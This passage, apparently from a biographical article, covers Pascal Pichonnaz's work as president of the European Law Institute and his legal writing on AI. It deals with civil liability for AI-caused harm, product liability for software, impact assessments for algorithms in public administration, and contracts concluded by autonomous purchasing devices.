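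Much of his later emphasis was on getting people to take part in the institute's work and use it. In his preface to the European Law Institute's *2023 Activity Report* (2023), he singled out three new formats. Webinars at the start of a project were meant to revive the members' consultative committees, and an annual Members' Day was meant to draw on members' ideas for topics. "High Level Fora" presented finished texts to lawmakers, judges and practitioners, and about 120 representatives of EU institutions, justice ministries and supreme courts attended them that year. In the institute's *ELI 2024 Annual Conference Brochure* (2024), he named the rule of law, digital governance, climate justice and sustainability among the central issues.

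According to the 2021 minutes, some Council members thought a climate justice project was too broad. Pichonnaz presented the Executive Committee's view that the Reporters should start work and narrow the scope later, since further debate might only cause delay. The Council approved the project but turned down another on food and farm law. Pichonnaz told the proposers of the second project that their timetable was unrealistic but that a narrower proposal would be welcome. In both cases he helped steer which projects went ahead and when, and left the wording to others.

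UNIDROIT was already a close partner. The two organisations had jointly written model European rules of civil procedure, and in December 2021 Pichonnaz announced that they would soon sign a four-year memorandum. He asked the Council for topics for UNIDROIT's 2023–2025 programme, and Christian Twigg-Flesner suggested global supply chains. That suggestion probably led to UNIDROIT's *ELI project proposal in the area of technology and global value chains* (2024). UNIDROIT's secretariat proposed joint exploratory work on the topic.

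When Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell proposed working with UNIDROIT on automated contracts, Pichonnaz advised against a joint project because UNIDROIT's three-year programme would make it hard to meet a European Commission deadline in 2023. He preferred to invite UNIDROIT as an observer. The ELI's project on algorithmic contracts was still under way in 2024.

Pichonnaz's role with UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, was mostly to represent the ELI. In 2023 he attended its annual session and two working group meetings. The European Commission paid the ELI an annual operating grant, and the ELI responded to its public consultations, including one on civil liability and artificial intelligence in January 2022.

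### The texts adopted during his terms

The ELI's own timeline and Orlando's list of recent approvals, with the family law guidelines added, give these main texts:

| Year | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Business and human rights; algorithmic decisions in public administration; digital assets as security; freedom of expression; a draft product liability directive |
| 2023 | Ecocide; electronic evidence in criminal cases; blockchain and smart contracts; workers' right to disconnect; company capital and sustainability |
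| 2024 | Constitutional principles of a European democracy; third-party funding of lawsuits; judicial independence; co-generated data |
| 2025 | Enforcement against digital assets; algorithmic contracts; cross-border family and succession matters outside court |

The list shows little of Pichonnaz's personal contribution, because many projects take years. The members approved principles for a data economy on 27 September 2021, twelve days after he took office, but the work was done under his predecessor. In October 2024, the Council voted unanimously for standards on judicial independence written with scholars from Mount Scopus in Jerusalem, as UIHJ (2024) reported. Pichonnaz opened that meeting and gave the president's report.

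### Rules for algorithms in public offices

He had a more direct, though still limited, part in the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). The rules are for public authorities that use software to make decisions or to help officials make them. The Reporters were Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, and the professors Paul Craig and Jens-Peter Schneider. Pichonnaz was one of four Assessors. He is not listed as a participant in any of the project team's 17 meetings, so his role was to review the text. By the time the ELI adopted it, he was also the institute's president.

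Suppose a city wants software that ranks applicants for public housing. A country that adopts the Model Rules would keep one list of systems that always need an impact assessment and another of systems that never do. If the housing software is on neither list, the city fills in a screening questionnaire and publishes its answers within two weeks. The city then carries out a full assessment if the risk is at least substantial.

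The city must then write a report on the system's purpose, training data, expected benefits and effects on rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. It must also consider whether its staff might trust the software too much and whether there are reasonable alternatives. If the risk is high, an independent expert board audits the report, with access to the source code and training data. The public then has at least 30 days to comment, and the city gives a reasoned final opinion. In an emergency, an authority can sometimes use the system first and carry out the assessment immediately afterwards.

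The city must carry out the assessment, but it can go ahead with the software even after a critical audit. This keeps the decision with the responsible authority and relies on publicity to restrain it. The weak point is the classification of risk. Unless a system is on the "always high risk" list, the authority decides in its own report whether the risk is high, and so whether the expert board and the public get involved. An authority in a hurry has a reason to choose a lower rating. The published screening answers and a separate supervisory authority only partly solve this problem.

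When the Council discussed the text in December 2021, the Assessor Ilaria Pretelli praised the team but asked for more on data monitoring and a clearer title. Schneider replied that the team had already taken up most of her comments and kept the title. Pichonnaz urged members to raise any fundamental concerns before the electronic vote. The Council approved the text on 22 January 2022, subject to the members' vote, in the European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022). The ELI had adopted it by 4 March, according to Monckton Chambers' *Philip Moser QC on Advisory Committee as ELI adopts Model Rules* (2022).

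The Reporters meant the rules to supplement the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and wanted the Act to leave member states room for them. Schneider presented the rules at a European Commission conference in June 2022 (*Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, 2022). The Polish prime minister's office initiated a translation, which was available by July, according to the European Law Institute's *AI and Public Administration* (2022). The translation is good evidence of official interest, but it doesn't show that Poland would enact the rules.

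### Seizing digital assets

If a debtor refuses to pay a court judgment, a bailiff can seize a car but may be unable to reach cryptocurrency without the debtor's private key, the secret code that controls it. UIHJ's *ELI Principles and Guidance for Enforcement Against Digital Assets* (2025) describes the ELI's framework for helping courts, lawmakers and enforcement agents address this problem. The Council approved the framework in March 2025, and the members approved it in May.

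Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wrote it with Jos Uitdehaag, and Sjef van Erp contributed until September 2022. Pichonnaz was president during both votes but is not a named drafter. Uitdehaag was first vice-president of the UIHJ, whose president has a seat on the ELI Council. Uitdehaag knew the practical problems, but his profession also has an interest in how much power enforcement agents receive. The ELI's safeguards are its conflict-of-interest rules, the outside reviewers and the two votes.

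### Legitimacy and influence

The ELI calls itself "The Voice of the European Legal Community", a claim that is open to challenge. In 2023, 59% of its members were academics, 26% lawyers and only 7% judges or judicial officials. Nobody outside the ELI elects the people who write or approve its texts. Speakers in the Council's debate on climate justice disagreed about participation. One said that campaign groups had their own agendas, while others pointed out that many of these groups employed law professors. A member also asked for more experts from Eastern Europe. Pichonnaz agreed on the need for diversity and passed the request on to the project team.

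Another concern is that the ELI regularly comments on proposals from the Commission, which also helps fund it. The Commission's grant of €210,000 made up between 27% and 30% of the ELI's income in 2024, depending on which of the ELI's own figures one uses. The ELI's guidelines allow outside funding only without conditions on the results. The Commission cut the budget for 2022, but Pichonnaz attributed this to the expectation that many meetings would be remote. The cut shows that the ELI depends financially on the Commission, but not that the Commission controls the content of its work.

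Influence is harder to establish. Robert Bray, who worked on the ELI's business and human rights report, told the Council in 2021 that the report "may have influenced" a legislative proposal by the European Parliament. Proving that it did would require tracing particular clauses from the report into the proposal and ruling out a common source.

The best reply to the complaint about legitimacy is that elected lawmakers remain free to ignore or change anything the ELI produces. This is convincing when a parliament debates the text properly, but less so when a ministry copies a technical draft almost unchanged. In that case a few Reporters have made most of the choices, and the ELI's own members could only accept or reject the whole draft.

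## What has he argued about artificial intelligence?

Pichonnaz approaches artificial intelligence as a private lawyer, asking mainly who pays when an AI system causes harm and whether a contract binds people when software made it for them. He has answered the contract question in his own name and has written about liability both alone and with others. The liability recommendations below come mostly from an ELI text with seven authors.

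### One accident under three kinds of liability

Switzerland has no liability statute specific to AI, so victims must rely on the ordinary rules. Suppose a self-learning cleaning robot in a railway station swerves and breaks a traveller's wrist. The operator serviced it on time, engineers find no programming error, and no one can prove negligence.

Article 41 of the Code of Obligations sets the general rule of fault liability. The traveller must prove harm, unlawfulness, a causal link and fault, meaning intention or negligence, as the Federal Office of Justice explains in its *Analyse juridique de base dans le cadre de l'état des lieux* (2024). Here the broken wrist and its cause are easy to prove, but the claim fails because nobody can prove negligence.

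Simple strict liability (*responsabilité objective simple*) does not require proof of personal fault. Under Article 56 of the Code, for example, if a dog bites a passer-by, the keeper is liable unless he proves that he took all the care the circumstances required or that the bite would have happened anyway. If the same rule covered robots, the traveller would win unless the operator could prove proper testing, supervision and maintenance, so a gap in the maintenance records would weaken the operator's case rather than the traveller's.

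Risk liability is stricter still, because anyone who runs a dangerous activity is liable for the harm typical of it, even after taking every precaution. Swiss law imposes it on the keepers of motor vehicles and the operators of aircraft, and requires them to carry insurance. If parliament extended it to cleaning robots, the operator would have to pay for the wrist injury no matter how good its records were.

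### The case for simple strict liability

In the title of his 2022 essay on liability for AI, published in a volume honouring Franz Werro, Pichonnaz calls simple strict liability a "solution nuancée" (a nuanced solution). The ELI's response to a European Commission consultation, published the same year, contains a detailed argument for a rule of this type. Pichonnaz signed the response with six other jurists.

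In that response, *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) considered a rebuttable presumption that the person behind an AI system had breached a duty of care. They thought it might strike the right balance between requiring victims to prove human misconduct, which would leave some without compensation, and applying strict liability for risk to every AI system, which would burden harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

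They gave three reasons. First, an outsider often cannot see how an AI system reached its result, so cannot identify the careless step in its design or monitoring. Second, designers and producers are better placed to prevent harm, and a presumption gives them a motive to build in safeguards and systems that can explain a loss. Third, the standard adjusts as technology changes, because the defendant must prove that it did everything reasonable given the knowledge of the time.

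The comparison with animals comes from the same text. A dog's behaviour may result from years of training in which nobody can identify a single mistake, and even a trained dog can act unpredictably. Many European laws therefore presume that the keeper was careless unless he proves otherwise. Koch and colleagues added that this should be harder to prove for more dangerous animals, which would let a court demand more from the operator of a surgical robot than from that of a vacuum cleaner.

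They would reserve risk liability for AI that is dangerous by its mere use. They did not think the "high-risk" label in the EU's draft AI Act was enough to justify it, because software that sorts job applications, for example, can threaten people's rights without being physically dangerous. They also rejected a single regime for all AI, and advised using the presumption only where proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult and costly for the victim.

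One objection to the presumption is that if the station's operator proves it was careful, an innocent traveller gets nothing from it, even though only the operator gained from using the robot. The best answer is that victims should be treated equally whether or not a robot caused the harm. Koch and colleagues asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to get compensation than someone hit by an ordinary one. Swiss law already makes employers liable for harm their staff cause at work unless they prove due care. A similar rule for robots would put the traveller in the same position as someone injured by a human cleaner.

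The seven authors also wanted to extend the rules on liability for helpers, so that a firm that would answer for a human assistant's mistake would also answer if it used a machine instead. Courts would at first measure the machine against a human. Once machines became better than humans at preventing harm, courts would measure it against comparable technology on the market.

The Office fédéral de la justice is wary of that analogy in contract law. It regards an AI application as a technical tool that a party uses at its own risk, and warns that too hastily treating the tool like a human helper could open gaps in liability. Both sides want much the same result, that a firm cannot blame its software, but they disagree about which legal rule should produce it.

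Pichonnaz returned to liability in 2026 with a 23-page chapter on AI and lack of diligence, which he wrote alone. It appeared in the proceedings of Fribourg's 2024 colloquium on civil liability, which he edited with Werro.

### Software as a product

Product liability law also lets the injured traveller claim against the manufacturer instead of the operator. Under the EU directive of 1985, a victim had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive was written for physical goods, which leave the factory once and then stay much the same. Koch and colleagues devoted the longer part of their response to updating it.

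They wanted the word "product" to cover software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. A developer who sells a program and updates it regularly does much the same job as one who offers it online, so they saw no reason to treat the two differently. They left out raw information such as map data, partly because its users will usually have a contract with the supplier.

Their treatment of mixed products favours the victim. If a smartwatch needs another company's app for its main functions and a flaw in the app causes injury, the victim should be able to sue the watchmaker alone. The watchmaker could then recover the money from the developer, with whom it usually has a contract. For connected devices that companies market and design to work together, the victim would only have to show that the combination was defective.

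The 1985 directive let a producer escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. But a car that was safe when sold may become dangerous after a faulty update. The authors therefore proposed that a producer who supplies updates should have this defence only if the defect was absent both at first circulation and at the latest update. A producer that blamed bad data from outside would have to prove that the data was to blame and that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter it out.

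They were more cautious about shifting the burden of proof for the causal link between defect and harm. They pointed out that what is hard for the victim to prove is often just as hard for the producer to disprove, so shifting the burden frequently decides the case. They preferred to require producers to keep logs and hand them over, with a presumption against those who refuse.

This caution fits the presumption of carelessness they considered for AI. An operator knows how it tested and supervised a robot, even if it cannot explain why the robot swerved. It is therefore fairer to ask the operator to prove that it took care than to ask it to explain the robot's behavior.

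Industry groups wanted much less. AmCham EU's *Civil liability* (2022), a position paper from a lobby for American companies in Europe, argued that liability for AI needed no legislative change. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, warned that overbroad and inflexible rules could hamper the development of AI. Koch and colleagues accepted that too much protection could discourage innovation, but thought that too little would damage consumers' trust in the technology. Neither side gave figures for the size of these effects.

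### What became of the EU proposals

The Commission published two proposals in September 2022. One was a new product liability directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. On several points the result is close to what the seven authors had asked for:

| Subject | ELI response (2022) | Directive (2024) |
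|---|---|---|
| Software | Treat software and AI as products | Covers software and AI systems |
| Updates | Hold producers liable for defects in their updates | Covers faulty updates and poor cybersecurity |
| Lost data | Count it as damage | Covers destroyed or corrupted data |
| Evidence | Logs and disclosure; caution about shifting proof of causation | Disclosure duties and presumptions of causation |
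| Ten-year limit on claims | Abolish it, above all for bodily injury | Keeps it, with 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly |

The overlap does not prove influence, because an expert group advising the Commission had already made some of the same suggestions in 2019, and the seven authors cited its report throughout.

In *Howald Moor* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland because a Swiss time limit had barred the claim of a man whose illness appeared decades after he was exposed to asbestos. Koch and colleagues cited the judgment as a reason to doubt the EU's ten-year limit.

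The other proposal, an AI liability directive, would have kept fault liability but made fault cases easier to bring. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and would have presumed that those who refused had breached a duty of care. If the victim proved a relevant breach, the court could have presumed under certain conditions that it caused the AI system's harmful output. A victim who couldn't prove a breach would normally still have lost. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

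### Where Switzerland stands

The Swiss Product Liability Act of 1993 largely follows the old EU directive. Scholars have argued for years about whether it covers software that is not part of a physical object, and by August 2024 the Federal Supreme Court had not decided the question. In a joint article in 2023, Pichonnaz and Bernhard Koch, the first author of the ELI response, examined the Commission's draft from a Swiss point of view. The Office fédéral de la justice cites them among the scholars who discuss a broad reading of the word "product" and the need for parliament to clarify it. It also relies on their article for the point that producers may now keep control of their goods after selling them, and for a detailed account of the changes the Swiss Act would need.

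Ariane Morin, writing in *Aspects juridiques de l'intelligence artificielle* (edited by Richa and Canapa, 2024), is more satisfied with the existing Act. She thinks it already meets most of the challenges of AI because its purpose and structure allow courts to treat software as a product. In her view, parliament would need only to introduce a duty to update software and abolish the rule that victims bear the first 900 francs of property damage to keep up with the EU. She cites Koch and Pichonnaz on the 900-franc rule.

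Morin's argument weakens the case for a special AI rule. A victim only has to show that the product was less safe than people could expect, not find the faulty line of code. A cleaning robot that runs into travellers probably fails that test, so the manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody can explain the accident. Simple strict liability would matter most where the product is sound, for instance if the operator put the robot in a crowded hall it was not designed for and left no usable evidence of carelessness. It would also help where product liability law does not cover the kind of loss.

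The Federal Office of Justice sees little urgency outside product liability. It thinks Swiss liability law is worded openly enough for courts to reach fair results, and notes that risk liability already covers self-driving cars and drones. Swiss courts lower the standard of proof for causation when strict proof is impossible by the nature of the case. They may take into account a party's refusal to hand over documents, but they do not automatically presume that the other side is right.

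In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and asked for a draft of the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not prescribe a particular liability regime. The Federal Office of Justice saw a general need to modernise the Product Liability Act, but by August 2024 neither the government nor parliament had taken a position on revising it.

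Parliament has gone further on sales law. In late 2023 it instructed the government to draft rules, modelled on EU law, that would require updates for digital products. Pichonnaz's expert group on guarantee rights in sales contracts is probably working on that reform.

### When a refrigerator orders the food

Pichonnaz set out his own view of contracts made by AI in the Fribourg university magazine Universitas (*Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2023). Under Swiss law, a contract requires two matching expressions of will. Programs have placed stock market orders for years without breaking this rule, because the program contains the will of a person who fixed its instructions in advance, such as which shares to buy under which conditions.

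Machine learning makes this harder to maintain. His example is a smart refrigerator. For some weeks it tracks what its owner eats, when guests come and perhaps how much the owner exercises, while the owner approves or corrects its orders. After that it buys and pays on its own, and may order champagne that no human decided to buy, because it has learned that a birthday is coming.

Pichonnaz argued that European legal systems will have to treat such a purchase as the owner's contract, because an owner who buys the refrigerator, trains it and lets it act alone consents to its dealings with suppliers and accepts the risk. He left open whether the law should classify the assistant as a representative, a helper or a mere tool.

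But he argued that consent must be informed, and compared the buyer with a patient before an operation. The seller should explain how the assistant works, what type of algorithm it uses and what risks it brings. This applies his earlier work on information duties to a new product.

He also considered a right to object. Suppose the refrigerator combines its data with data from the owner's fitness watch, concludes that the household eats too many calories and switches to low-fat butter. Requiring approval for every order would defeat the purpose of the device. Pichonnaz suggested that it could instead notify the owner of a significant change in its purchases, and the owner could then refuse it.

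He acknowledged that "significant" is hard to define. A supplier also needs to know whether an order is final before packing the food. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases does not solve this, because it excludes goods that spoil quickly. A right to object would work best if the owner had to use it before the order went out, so that the supplier never dealt with a contract that might be undone.

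Standard terms raise a further problem, since no human reads them when one machine buys from another. Pichonnaz asked whether suppliers should have to publish their terms in machine-readable form, and whether an assistant could refuse suppliers whose terms differed from a set standard. He presented these as open questions for the ELI's project on algorithmic contracts.

A year later, the Office fédéral de la justice was less concerned, finding no practical problems with AI in contracts so far and no need for legislation. In July 2024 the UN trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law under which a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system helped to make it. The model law supports Pichonnaz's starting point, but it does not settle how much consumers must know before letting an automated system shop for them.

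His other work on AI and consumers includes a chapter on the future of consumer protection, which concludes a 2023 book on how the EU governs AI. In September 2025 he and Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska wrote the ELI's response to a consultation on the EU's consumer agenda for 2025–2030. According to its title in his list of publications, the response covers competitiveness, a revised information model, and the use of AI and other technologies.

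### Courts and teaching

Pichonnaz has also lectured on AI in the courts. He spoke about its use in small claims in 2021 and gave a public lecture at Fribourg in November 2023. The announcement for that lecture, University of Fribourg's *AI as assistant to judges or their future substitute* (2023), describes AI as a possible assistant, sparring partner or replacement for judges. The lecture was due to cover the benefits and risks, and whether rules such as the AI Act would be enough to prevent social disruption, but the announcement does not include his conclusions.

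That lecture was part of a series for a new master's minor in digital society. He also teaches law courses on AI. In December 2025 he opened a panel discussion on AI and the law and moderated its session on legal practice, ethics and education, according to the programme, University of Fribourg's *AI and the Law Panel Discussion* (2025). The speakers in his session included a computer scientist, a law firm partner, a Microsoft lawyer and people from companies that sell AI tools to lawyers.

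He also published a one-page piece, "In AI we trust?", in a Swiss construction law review in 2024, and wrote a nine-page foreword on AI and the law for the *Revue de droit suisse* in 2025.
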